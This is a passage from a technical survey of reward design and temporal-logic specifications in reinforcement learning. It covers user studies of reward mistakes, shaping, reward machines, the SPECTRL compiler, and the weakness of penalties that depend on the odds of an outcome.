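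This test is looser than the formal definition because it leaves out the participant's own algorithm and settings. It shows that people passed over a reward that would have done better in a different set-up, but not that the reward they chose was better in their own. When Booth and colleagues instead averaged the scores over all three algorithms, the share fell to 11 of 24 (46%).

### Scoring states instead of adding up rewards

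Most of the experts (83%) designed their rewards by judging how good each state was. Participant P25, for example, thought that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and quenching thirst mattered more than ending hunger. The resulting reward was [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0].

P25's reward ranks individual moments sensibly, but the agent maximises the sum of its rewards. It gets 0.3 points for every step it spends hungry but not thirsty, so it can collect points forever by standing at the water and drinking. Booth and colleagues found that this is the best policy under that reward.

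A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that the food is d steps from the water. The agent sets out after a drink, eats until it gets thirsty, and walks back to drink again. If it becomes thirsty on the way to the food, it turns round at once. The calculation makes three further assumptions:

- The 10% chance of thirst applies at the end of every step except one spent drinking.
- The reward for a step depends on the agent's state at the end of it.
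- Discounting and the limit of 200 steps do not matter.

The chance of reaching the food before thirst sets in is s = 0.9ᵈ, which is 0.729 for three steps and 0.387 for nine. The average round trip then looks like this:

| State | P25's reward | Steps per trip | d = 3 | d = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 | 11(1 − s) | 2.98 | 6.74 |
| Only hungry | 0.3 | 9(1 − s) + 1 | 3.44 | 6.51 |
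| Only thirsty | −0.35 | s | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Neither | 1.0 | 9s | 6.56 | 3.49 |
| Length of trip | | 21 − 10s | 13.71 | 17.13 |
| Total reward | | | 4.36 | −1.43 |
| Average reward per step | | | 0.32 | −0.08 |

Staying at the water earns 0.30 per step. At a distance of three steps, fetching food earns almost the same, and which policy earns more depends on details such as whether the agent gets thirsty before or after it eats. At nine steps, fetching food earns much less, because the agent spends so much of the trip both hungry and thirsty, at −1 per step. Yet an agent that fetched food would still be free of hunger for about 45 of 200 steps, compared with none if it stayed at the water.

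If P25 had kept the other three numbers, fetching food would have been the better strategy only with a reward for being only hungry below about 0.32 in the near layout and below about −0.32 in the far one. These limits depend on the distance, so they can't be determined from a ranking of states.

The same arithmetic fits the result of another participant, P23, who wrote [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. This reward function gives 0.50 per step at the water, while fetching food gives 0.62 at three steps and 0.39 at nine. Booth and colleagues found it valid in the easy layout and invalid in the hard one. It failed in the hard layout even though P23 was among the 30% of experts who talked about how rewards accumulate, and remarked that an agent rewarded for being hungry but not thirsty would rather stay at the water.

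The engineer who rewards the drone for every step at q makes the same mistake. Potential-based shaping is a safe way to use such a ranking. If P25 had kept [0, 0, 1, 1] as the task reward and used the four scores as potentials, an agent that stayed hungry but not thirsty would have received γ × 0.3 − 0.3 per step, or −0.003 at γ = 0.99. The agent would gain by moving to a better state but not by staying there.

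Another remedy lets the designer think in terms of good and bad states but restricts the rewards assigned to them. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022) addresses tasks in which the agent should reach good states and avoid bad ones. Better policies reach the good states sooner and more reliably, and stay out of the bad ones for longer. The paper's rule for assigning rewards requires no knowledge of the environment and guarantees a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy improves on one of these counts without doing worse on another. The guarantee covers tasks with goals to reach and dangers to avoid, whereas in Hungry Thirsty the agent should eat as often as it can.

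### How far the evidence reaches

All the experimental evidence from Booth and colleagues comes from one small grid world, as they acknowledge. The participants were mostly students with an hour to spend, and a professional team with weeks might find more of its mistakes. But real tasks are harder in ways the study left out. The participants had to choose only four numbers, and they knew exactly how the researchers would measure success, which in many projects is itself difficult to decide.

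The study also has no comparison group that wrote specifications, so it shows that trained people often get a reward wrong but not whether they would write a correct formula. Such a group was hardly possible for this task, because "eat as often as possible" means maximizing a total, which LTL cannot express. Booth and colleagues suggest that reward machines might help designers by giving the reward more structure, but they did not test this.

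The results also do not show that a correct reward is always hard to write. For Hungry Thirsty, the correct reward is a direct translation of the task, and people ran into trouble when they tried to help the agent learn. Several groups of researchers have therefore kept hand-written rewards and worked on how people write them.

### One reward per environment

A designer usually wants one reward that works in many environments, but adjusting a weight to correct the behaviour in one environment may spoil it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate reward for each environment, and software then combines them.

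In the earlier drone example, a penalty of 5 points per step in region O is enough on a map where the detour takes 40 extra steps, but the penalty must exceed 6.7 on a map where the detour takes 200. Working on one map at a time, the engineer could set the penalty to 5 for the first and 10 for the second without looking for a value that suits both.

The software treats each of these rewards as evidence about the true one. Let θ stand for a candidate set of true weights, and let ξᵢ be the best trajectory in environment i under the reward that the designer wrote for it. Ratner and colleagues assume that the chance of the designer writing that reward is proportional to

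exp(β · R(ξᵢ; θ))

Here R(ξᵢ; θ) is the return of the trajectory under the candidate weights, and β measures how reliable the designer is. A candidate is therefore likely if the designer's chosen behaviour in each environment scores well under it compared with the behaviour other rewards would have produced. The software multiplies these probabilities across environments, and the robot plans with the mean of the resulting weight distribution. For the two drone maps, the most likely penalties are those that make the detour the better route on both. The result could still fail on a third map with a 400-step detour, which needs a penalty above 13.3.

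In a first study, 30 people recruited online tuned rewards for five grid worlds, both one at a time and all together. In a second study, 60 people set four weights for a robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Across the two studies, designing rewards for one environment at a time took 51.4% less time than designing for all of them together, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. It also reduced regret, the true reward that the robot's plan loses compared with the best plan, by 69.8% in environments the participants had not seen.

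Some of the advantage of designing rewards separately might come from the statistical inference rather than from splitting up the work. Ratner and colleagues checked this by applying the same inference to the jointly designed rewards. This lowered regret, but separate design still did significantly better.

The gain from separate design depends on how well the problem divides. In three follow-up experiments with 80 people each, separate design cut time by 25.7% and regret by 43.6% on average. It had little or no advantage when every environment contained all five types of terrain, because the designer then had to balance all the weights each time. The time saving was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. Participants were shown the path the robot should take, so they never had to decide what they wanted.

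### Checking a reward against a ranking

Training an agent is a slow way to find out that a reward is wrong. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a check that needs no training once some example trajectories are available. A person who knows the task ranks the trajectories, and software computes the return of each under the proposed reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

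σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in the person's ranking and under the reward, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X₀ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ counts those tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 to 1. It is a version of Kendall's tau, which Booth and colleagues used to compare rankings of rewards.

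In one example, a reward function gives a car 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would presumably prefer the parked car. The three outcomes and the policy form six pairs, and the reward function matches the person's preference on five of them and not on the sixth, which gives σ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

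The example also shows a weakness of the coefficient, which counts every pair equally even though the single wrong pair here determines whether the car accepts a one-in-ten chance of a crash. A designer needs to look at the individual pairs as well as the score, and the set must include the kinds of behaviour that matter. For P25's reward, the most informative comparison is between an agent that stays at the water and one that fetches food from the far corner.

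In runs that never end, potential-based shaping does not change the best policy, and it does not change the coefficient either, as long as the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

Two small studies tested whether the coefficient helps practitioners. The second appears in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026).

| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
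|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty | Set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft |
| Participants | 11, each with and without the coefficient | 11: six with it and five without |
| Measure of success | Share of choices that led to better-trained agents | Share of landings on the target pad |
| Without the coefficient | 65% | 20% |
| With the coefficient | 93%, or 95% with an added plot of the rankings | 63% |
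| Reported mental workload | Fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale (1.83 with the plot) | About 30% lower |

In the first study, guessing would have given the right answer half the time, so the practitioners did only slightly better than chance when they saw the rewards alone. They also took about twice as long, 661 seconds compared with 334, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Neither time includes ranking the trajectories. The software had ranked them by the true measure of the task, which gave the participants a strong hint that a real expert's ranking might not provide.

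The second study is more realistic, because the participants set the weights themselves and a person had judged the trajectories, but its numbers are very uncertain. The standard error for the group without the coefficient was 20 percentage points, as one complete success and four complete failures would produce. Those five participants could already see the return of every trajectory, so the comparison isolates the benefit of a single summary score. People still adjusted their weights 44 times on average with that score, compared with 50 without it.

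### Learning the correction or the weights

To spare people this tuning, Muslimani and colleagues turned the coefficient into a training target called Soft-TAC. It replaces the yes-or-no count of matching pairs with a smooth function of the difference in return, so software can adjust the weights step by step. With 148 comparisons from one person, Soft-TAC found Lunar Lander weights that led to successful landings 70% of the time. A standard method for learning from preferences reached 50%, though the difference could be due to chance. The game's own hand-written reward reached 100%.

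Other methods start from a flawed reward and repair it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's reward and learn a correction g to add to it:

1. The software trains an agent on the current reward.
2. A person compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as an older controller. The reference need not be good.
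3. The software adjusts g to fit these preferences. It keeps g near zero where the original reward already agreed with the person. Where they disagreed, it prefers lowering the reward of the rejected trajectory to raising that of the preferred one.
4. The process repeats with the corrected reward.

The third step is based on a guess that designers more often reward bad behaviour too much than good behaviour too little. P25's reward fits this pattern. So does one of the test problems, in which a reward for high average speed led self-driving cars to block a motorway entrance so that nobody could merge in front of them.

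On four problems, the method matched or beat every alternative, including methods that learned a reward from scratch. But a program that knew the true reward supplied the preferences, and the averages cover only three training runs. On the insulin dosing problem, training longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse again.

A third approach derives the weights from questions about trade-offs. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) first has the designer ask why each objective matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction", for example, both matter because they save time. The designer then picks measurable quantities for the reward, leaving out any that the others already account for. Finally, the designer fits the weights by answering questions about hypothetical trajectories.

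For the drone, the software might ask whether a single step inside O is acceptable if it saves 50 steps of flight. If the owner says no, the penalty for O must be more than 50 times the penalty for a step, and the software can discard every set of weights that violates this. In theory, if the owner's answers never contradict each other, each well-chosen question eliminates roughly half of the remaining possibilities, and the number of questions needed grows slightly faster than the number of weights and logarithmically with the required precision. If the owner refuses every such trade, they have a rule in mind, and no answer will determine a finite weight for it.

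Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, also use imagined trajectories, but let language models propose the quantities to measure. They simulated the answers too, with 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons per reward. When another language model judged the trajectories using a realistic description of the aims, the alignment coefficient for one insulin-dosing reward was 0.85, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward directly. For one of the traffic rewards, writing the reward directly did better, with a coefficient of 0.27 compared with −0.03. The researchers leave open whether people can judge imagined trajectories, some of which could never happen.

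### Fine control through weights

The weights cause a lot of trouble, but they also let the designer directly adjust behaviour by degrees. Muslimani and colleagues demonstrated this in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the reward combines terms for progress, overtaking, collisions and other events. They learned some of the weights from preferences, but a designer could set the same weights by hand.

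| Weights | Overtaking | Penalty for collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Aggressive style | 2.7 | Near 0 |
| Timid style | 0 | 2.4 |

Agents trained with the aggressive weights tried to overtake far more often than those trained with the timid weights. They also collided and left the track more often, but they finished in higher positions. In solo time trials, raising the weight on progress from 1 to 7 cut the average lap time from 276.0 to 270.7 seconds.

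A designer can use a true-or-false rule to forbid collisions, but not to make the agent drive slightly more boldly. With a weighted reward, the designer can do this by changing one number, but must train the agent again to see the effect.

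## How a specification language turns a task description into a reward

Part of the case for declarative specifications is that a compiler, a program that translates one language into another, can do the numerical work of designing a reward. Researchers have built such compilers since 2016. These compilers do much of the arithmetic, but people still choose what to measure and on what scale.

### Scoring a whole run

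The first step was to give formulas a quantitative semantics, so that a formula returns a number instead of true or false. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, did this for truncated LTL, a version of LTL for finite runs of any length. Its basic statements are comparisons, such as "the distance to q is less than 1", and the score of each is the margin by which it holds. A drone 0.4 units from q scores 0.6, and one 5 units away scores −4. Larger formulas follow simple rules:

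- "not" reverses the sign;
- "and" takes the lowest score of its parts, and "or" the highest;
- "always" takes the lowest score over all steps, and "eventually" the highest.

Suppose the drone comes within 0.4 units of q and later within 0.3 units of p, stays at least 1.5 units from region O, and lands with 2 units of fuel. The four parts of the task score 0.6, 0.7, 1.5 and 2, and the run's score is the lowest of these, 0.6. A positive score means the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score means it does not. The agent receives the score as its reward at the end of the run.

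Li and colleagues compared this reward with hand-written ones based on weighted distances. On a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point and avoid two obstacles, a well-tuned hand-written reward did about as well. When the arm had to visit three points in a fixed order, the formula-based reward did much better. However, the researchers judged every policy by the formula's own score, which favours the agent trained on it.

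A test on a real Baxter robot avoids this problem. The robot had to place bread in a toaster and let go at the right moment. Trained on the formula, it succeeded in all ten trials, but with the hand-written reward it never learned when to open its gripper. The researchers had tuned that reward's weights by hand because an exhaustive search on a physical robot would have taken too long.

Because "and" in the formula returns only the lowest score, the choice of units affects what the agent works on. The gripper's position ran from 0 to 100, so Li and colleagues rescaled its scores by hand to match the others. The reward also arrives only at the end of the run, and the agent gets no signal along the way about which part of the task comes next.

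### Reward machines

A reward machine keeps track of the current stage. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018. For a given set of propositions, states and actions, a reward machine has five parts, (U, u₀, E, δᵤ, δᵣ):

- U is a finite set of machine states, u₀ is the starting state, and E is a set of states that end the run.
- δᵤ(u, σ) is the next machine state, where σ is the set of propositions that are now true according to the labelling function.
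- δᵣ(u) is the reward function R(s, a, s′) that applies while the machine is in state u. In a "simple" reward machine, δᵣ(u, σ) is just a number.

In the main example, a robot has to fetch coffee and bring it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The task has the same structure as the drone's, with coffee as q, the office as p and decorations as O.

| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward | Reward with shaping |
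|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Nothing relevant | No coffee yet | 0 | 0.09 |
| No coffee yet | Gets coffee | Has coffee | 0 | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Steps on a decoration | End | 0 | 0.9 |
| Has coffee | Nothing relevant | Has coffee | 0 | 0.1 |
| Has coffee | Reaches the office | End | 1 | 2 |
| Has coffee | Steps on a decoration | End | 0 | 1 |

Software computes the last column. It treats the machine as a small decision problem in which the robot can make any event happen at will. With γ = 0.9, having coffee is worth 1 and not having it is worth 0.9. The software uses the negatives of these values as potentials, sets the potential to zero at the end, and applies the formula for potential-based shaping.

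The reward of 0.9 for breaking a decoration doesn't favour that behaviour over wandering forever without coffee. The wandering robot collects 0.09 per step, which also adds up to 0.9 with discounting, and both behaviours were worth 0 before shaping. A robot that gets coffee on its first step and delivers it on its second receives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is also 0.9 more than before.

This shaping sped up ordinary Q-learning in grid worlds but did not help in continuous environments. Reusing experience worked better. After each step, the software works out what the reward and next stage would have been in every machine state, and the agent learns from all of these cases. If the robot reaches the office without coffee, an ordinary learner finds out only that the office is a bad place to look for coffee. With this method, the robot also learns the way to the office, which it will need later.

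In one test, a simulated robot with six joints had to run back and forth between two points. With reused experience, it completed about nine laps per run by the end of training. The same algorithm without reuse was no better than a random policy after 30 million steps, which took over three days.

Another method learns a separate policy for each transition of the machine. It often learns faster at first, but each policy is learned without regard to what comes next. The coffee robot goes to the nearest coffee machine even if another would shorten the whole trip. The running robot reached each turning point at full speed, overshot it, and completed only about six laps.

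### Compiling other languages into reward machines

A person can draw a reward machine directly, but *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) lets people write in a more convenient language. The designer lists formulas with a reward for each, and software combines the formulas' automata into a single reward machine, which gives rewards in the same way as a restraining bolt.

This works for any language whose formulas translate into finite automata. Camacho and colleagues list several versions of LTL, regular expressions (patterns for matching sequences, often used in text search), and parts of TLA+ (for designing computer systems) and Golog (for programming agents). A learning algorithm for reward machines then works with all of them.

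In the worst case, the size of an automaton built from an LTL formula grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length, although existing tools work well in practice. Combining automata multiplies their sizes, so three automata with four states each can produce one with 64 states.

The designer also has to consider when the machine gives the reward. The drone's formula becomes true when the drone reaches p after q, and it stays true as long as the drone is safe. Unless the run ends at p, the drone collects the reward again at every later step, much like the drone that hovers at q to collect a badly written bonus. Camacho and colleagues prevent this in the coffee task by adding a clause that allows a robot with coffee to be in the office only at the last step. The compiler does not add this clause, so the designer has to notice the problem.

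### SPECTRL

Jothimurugan and colleagues combined an automaton with distance scores in a tool called SPECTRL, so that the agent gets credit both for finishing a stage and for getting closer to the end of one. The language has four constructs:

- "achieve b" means reaching a state where b is true.
- "φ ensuring b" means doing task φ while b is true at every step.
- "φ₁; φ₂" means doing φ₁ and then φ₂.
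- "φ₁ or φ₂" means doing at least one of them.

The drone's task becomes:

achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O ∧ fuel > 0)

The scores follow the same rules as in truncated LTL. "Achieve" takes the highest score over the run, "ensuring" takes the lowest, and "or" takes the higher of two scores. For a sequence, the software looks for the split of the run that maximizes the lower of the two parts' scores.

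That split is known only after the run, but the drone needs to track its current stage during the flight. The compiler therefore builds a task monitor, an automaton with registers that store numbers.

| Monitor state | Stage | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heading for q | The drone is less than 1 unit from q |
| 2 | Has reached q | The visit to q and the constraints so far have positive scores |
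| 3 | Heading for p | The drone is less than 1 unit from p |
| 4 | Done | None |

Register x₁ stores the score for reaching q, and x₂ stores the score for reaching p. Registers x₃ and x₄ store the smallest distance to O and the lowest fuel level so far. The reward for a finished flight is the smallest of the four values.

The agent's state now includes the monitor state and the registers as well as the drone's position and fuel. Its actions include choosing when to advance the monitor. A drone 0.9 units from q could count the visit at once, for a score of 0.1, or fly closer first for a higher score.

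Before shaping, every unfinished flight has a reward of minus infinity, which gives the agent nothing to learn from. The compiler replaces this with:

R = (best α) + 2C_u(d − D) + C_ℓ

Here α measures how close the drone is to the next monitor state, and the formula uses the highest value of α since the drone entered its current state. The term d is the number of transitions on the longest path from the start to the current monitor state, and D is the largest d for any monitor state, which is 3 for the drone. C_u is an upper bound on the absolute value of α, and C_ℓ is lower than the reward of any finished flight.

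Suppose that C_u = 20 and C_ℓ = −1. Four flights then earn these rewards:

| Flight | Final monitor state | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never gets closer than 4 units to q | 1 (d = 0) | (1 − 4) + 40 × (0 − 3) − 1 | −124 |
| Reaches q, then gets no closer than 6 units to p | 3 (d = 2) | (1 − 6) + 40 × (2 − 3) − 1 | −46 |
| Finishes with the scores from the earlier example | 4 | Lowest of 0.6, 0.7, 1.5 and 2 | 0.6 |
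| The same, but clips O on the way to p | 4 | Lowest of 0.6, 0.7, 0 and 2 | 0 |

Each monitor transition adds 40 points, which is as much as α can vary, so a flight that gets further through the task never scores lower than one that gets stuck earlier. The person does not have to decide how much reward visiting q should earn relative to visiting p.

The rewards rank individual flights correctly, but the agent maximises its average reward. With these numbers, a policy that always clips O averages 0. A policy that finishes safely 98% of the time and otherwise ends with −46 averages about −0.33, so the agent would prefer the policy that always clips O. Jothimurugan and colleagues' guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy applies only to deterministic environments.

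### What the SPECTRL experiments measured

The main experiments used seven tasks for a simulated robot that moves in two dimensions. The robot's environment had a starting point, an obstacle and up to five targets to visit in order. One task added a fuel limit, and another offered a choice between two first targets. Jothimurugan and colleagues compared SPECTRL with truncated LTL and with the constrained cross-entropy method, a learning algorithm that takes an objective and safety constraints separately. They also tested SPECTRL without the shaping for unfinished runs.

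SPECTRL came close to 100% success in all five runs on the first five tasks, and in four of five runs on the two longest tasks. The published curves leave out the best and worst of the five runs for each method, so they presumably omit the failed runs. Truncated LTL performed similarly on three of the simpler tasks, at least in some runs, but learned more slowly on two of them. The constrained method did worse once the fuel limit was added.

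Both competing methods did badly on the three tasks with three or more targets in sequence, partly because their policies received only the robot's current state as input. SPECTRL's policy also received information from the monitor about which targets the robot had already visited. The comparison therefore measures the combined benefit of memory and the reward. Without reward shaping, SPECTRL also struggled on the long tasks.

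These experiments measure how well agents learn, not how much work people save. No one outside the research team wrote a specification, and none of the comparison methods used a reward that an engineer had written for the task. The results support the claim that a compiler can produce a working reward, but they don't show how long an engineer would have needed to match it.

### Microsoft's Inkling goals

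Zhao and Campos (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks*, took the idea into a commercial product. They added goals to Inkling, the language of Microsoft's Bonsai platform for training industrial controllers. A user writes a line such as:

reach PhotoPoint: distance_to_q in Goal.RangeBelow(1)

The language has five commands. "Reach" means getting a value into a range, "drive" means getting it there and keeping it there, and "avoid" means keeping it out. "Minimize" and "maximize" push a value as low or as high as possible, which plain LTL cannot express. The version described did not yet have "then", "until", "and" or "or", so a user could not tell the drone to visit q before p.

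Behind the scenes, software translates the goals into an extension of truncated LTL, builds an automaton and computes a reward for every step. It also makes several adjustments:

- It samples each variable to estimate its range and divides the scores by that range, which Li and colleagues had done by hand.
- It makes the reward rise twice as steeply inside the target range as outside it.
- It limits the reward for each step to between −2 and 2.
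- If a run ends early, it adds 2 points for every remaining step after a success and subtracts 2 for each after a failure. In a run of up to 100 steps, success at step 60 earns an extra 80 points. Without this adjustment, the agent might delay success to keep collecting rewards, or fail early to escape penalties.

The compiler's developers chose the limit of 2 because it worked best for most practical problems in trial runs. They did this tuning once so that users would not have to repeat it for every task. Sparing users that work is probably the strongest practical argument for the compiler premise.

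Zhao and Campos go further and write that their experiments show "great ease of use". Their evidence is a set of successful training runs in which agents balanced a ball on a plate, filled a tank, cut costs in a simulated factory and controlled a chemical reactor. The reactor goal was to bring the concentration within 0.25 of its target, and the agent eventually got within 0.08. But Zhao and Campos did not report how long the goals took to write, did not watch any customers write them, and did not compare them with hand-written rewards.

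The platform plausibly made checking easier by reporting how often the agent met each goal and how far it fell short, which is simpler to interpret than a total reward of, say, 412.

### The work left to people

Even with a compiler, someone has to supply quite a lot:

- **The propositions and the labelling function.** Camacho and colleagues leave both to the programmer. If the agent sees only camera images, there may be no ready-made variable for "at q".
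- **The distance measures.** In SPECTRL, the user gives each basic statement a score that is positive exactly when the statement is true, and higher the more clearly it holds.
- **Scales, bounds and weights.** SPECTRL needs C_u and C_ℓ, and a list of formulas needs a reward for each one.
- **Enough detail.** A formula can describe the task correctly and still give the agent too little help to learn it.

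A compiler for advice leaves similar gaps for a person to fill. Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, turn a formula into reward shaping. For example, a cleaning robot might be advised to "always keep the human in view", because people tend to leave litter. The software finds every action after which the robot can be sure of following the advice, and gives these actions a constant potential C. All other actions get a lower potential, d(s, a). A person chooses both C and d. In the cleaning example, C is 1 and d is minus the distance to the nearest safe state.

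Jiang and colleagues say this is less error-prone than writing a shaping function by hand, but their experiments tested only how agents learn. As with R-MAX, imperfect advice did not rule out the best policy, and here the robot still learned faster than without advice. A method that strictly enforced the same advice did not find the best policy.

### Monitors that pay at every step

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, by Adalat and Belardinelli (2026), directly compares compiled rewards with hand-written ones, which few papers do. Its quantitative reward monitor uses scores between 0 and 1 and updates the formula's value after every step, so the agent receives rewards throughout the run, without the minus infinity that SPECTRL has to repair. The monitor's size grows only linearly with the size of the formula. If the agent breaks a safety rule, its reward is zero or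 a fixed penalty for the rest of the run, whatever else it achieves.

Their example is CartPole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. The specification has two formulas with weights: F G reach_goal with weight 2, and G balanced with weight 4. The scores behind them are:

balanced = (0.209 − |angle|) / 0.209, or 0 if the angle exceeds 0.209 radians

reach_goal = current position / goal position, or 0 if the position is 0.01 or less

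This looks a lot like a hand-written reward. A person has chosen two measures, a cut-off for each and two weights. The formulas add requirements on behaviour over time, such as the cart staying at the goal once it gets there, but much of the numerical work is now in the labelling function.

Adalat and Belardinelli tested three rewards in each of 12 environments: the environment's original hand-written reward, a quantitative monitor, and a monitor based on true-or-false formulas. They measured task completion, averaged over all of training, with a score that they defined for each environment. These are seven of the results:

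| Environment | Hand-written reward | Quantitative monitor | True-or-false monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 94.8% | 4.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 72.1% | 45.0% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 42.3% | 37.0% |
| Lunar Lander | 57.5% | 45.6% | 43.4% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 52.8% | 46.5% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 28.7% | 27.1% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 59.0% | 62.2% |

The quantitative monitor beat the true-or-false one in 11 of the 12 environments, by a huge margin in Acrobot, but the hand-written reward beat the quantitative monitor in nine. The comparison somewhat favors the hand-written rewards, because some of them use information that the agent cannot observe, while the researchers limited their specifications to what it can. They did not record how long the specifications or the hand-written rewards took to write.

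The quantitative monitor lost to the true-or-false monitor once, in Frozen Lake, which contradicts the researchers' statement that the quantitative version always does at least as well. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that distances can mislead in grid worlds because a straight-line measure ignores obstacles, so it can reward an agent for walking up to a wall. A drone with building O between it and q has the same problem, because its distance score rises until it reaches the wall and then falls as it starts to go around.

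### Refining a specification automatically

A formula can also be too coarse to learn from. Suppose the region labelled "q" includes a walled courtyard, and a drone that lands there cannot take off again. Landing there completes the first half of the task, which is to reach q, but the drone will never get to p. The specification is correct, since any flight that satisfies it does what the owner wants, but the agent keeps learning to land in the courtyard.

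Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, built a tool called AutoSpec to fix such problems. It works on SPECTRL specifications, which it represents as a graph. Each node is a region to reach, and each edge is the task of getting from one region to the next without leaving the safe area. When the policy for an edge fails too often, AutoSpec looks at sample runs and tries four changes in turn:

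1. It cuts the target region down to the part that successful runs reached, and bans areas where runs went wrong. In two tests, success rose from 15% to 85% and from 30% to 75%.
2. It adds a waypoint in the area where successful runs were halfway. Success rose from 20% to 90%.
3. It separates starting points that led to success from those that led to failure, and keeps the good ones. Success rose from 40% to 80%. This change would remove the courtyard from the drone's region q.
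4. It adds a detour through another region that is already in the specification, which helped when the direct route was blocked.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. The refined specification therefore never allows behaviour that the original ruled out, although it may exclude some acceptable flights. AutoSpec cannot help an owner who wrote the wrong formula, because it only makes the existing one stricter.

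In larger tests with 100 rooms and random layouts, AutoSpec raised success from about 20% to 60%, which is still far too low for a real drone. This took 390 seconds on average, compared with about 240 without refinement. The researchers deliberately set the target too high, at 99%, to see the full effect of the changes.

AutoSpec also needs some successful runs to learn from. Ambadkar and colleagues got these results with a learning algorithm that explores one edge thoroughly before moving on. When they used an algorithm that spread its effort over all the edges, some edges had no successes, and AutoSpec could not refine them.

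### Temporal Behavior Trees

A compiler may use one structure for the task, another for the reward and a third for deciding what to practise first. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, use a single tree for all of these. Its leaves are formulas in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for numerical measurements with optional time limits. The inner nodes combine them:

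- a sequence node requires one behaviour and then another;
- a parallel node requires at least M of its branches to succeed;
- a fallback node offers alternatives;
- a repetition node requires the same behaviour a given number of times.

The parallel node makes some tasks much shorter to write. A user who wants the agent to visit a starting point and then at least three of five targets needs one sequence node and one parallel node with M = 3. An equivalent LTL formula has to list all ten ways to choose three targets from five. The drone's tree has a parallel node with M = 2, whose branches are the sequence "reach q, then p" and the rule "always safe".

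The reward for each step is based on the change in the tree's score for the run so far. Once the drone has entered O, nothing it does later can raise the lowest safety score, so with this reward alone it would have no reason to leave. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner therefore add a penalty for every step on which the drone breaks a safety rule. A parallel node's score depends on a single branch at any moment, so progress on the others would otherwise go unrewarded, and they add another term that gives credit for progress on every branch.

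They also derive a minimum success rate from the average reward. Let U be the final score of a run, scaled and discounted, minus its safety penalties. A failed run has a U of at most zero. If the highest possible U is 1 and a policy averages 0.7, the policy must satisfy the task in at least 70% of runs, because no successful run can contribute more than 1. The bound can be very loose. For a policy that always succeeds with a U of 0.1, it guarantees only a 10% success rate. Maximizing the average reward would also favor a riskier policy with a higher average over this one.

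The tree also sets the training schedule. The agent practises the leaves first, then the larger branches, and moves on when its score is high enough. If learning stalls, software divides a run into its subtasks, scores each one and directs training to the weakest. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner tested the approach on six specifications in discrete and continuous environments. The scores can also help a person check a trained policy. For example, a drone owner could see that the flight to q is reliable and that most runs fail on the return to p. The user still has to choose the scales for the main reward, the safety penalty and the credit for parallel branches.

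## What rewards and logical specifications can each express

The case for declarative specifications depends on software being able to turn a formula into a reward without changing its meaning. The best policy under that reward must also be the one most likely to satisfy the formula. For some simple tasks, no reward meets this condition. Other goals are easy to express as a reward but impossible to express as a formula.

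### A penalty that depends on the odds

Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, object to reward functions because the right numbers change with the environment. Their example gives an agent two actions. For the drone, these could be two routes to q:

- The direct route clips region O for one step and then always reaches q.
- The outer route avoids O, but with probability p a gust pins the drone against the building, inside O, for good.

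The owner wants the best chance of reaching q without ever touching O. That chance is 0 on the direct route and 1 − p on the outer route, so the outer route is better whenever p is below 1.

Now suppose that an engineer gives 1 point for reaching q and subtracts r points for every step in O, with γ = 0.8. The drone reaches q on its second step by either route, so the returns are:

direct: 0.8 − r

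outer: 0.8(1 − p) − pr(1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr

The outer route has the higher return only if r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p.

| Chance p of getting stuck | Penalty r that makes the outer route best |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | More than 0.053 |
| 0.10 | More than 0.16 |
| 0.15 | More than 0.48 |
| 0.19 | More than 3.04 |
| 0.20 or higher | No penalty works |

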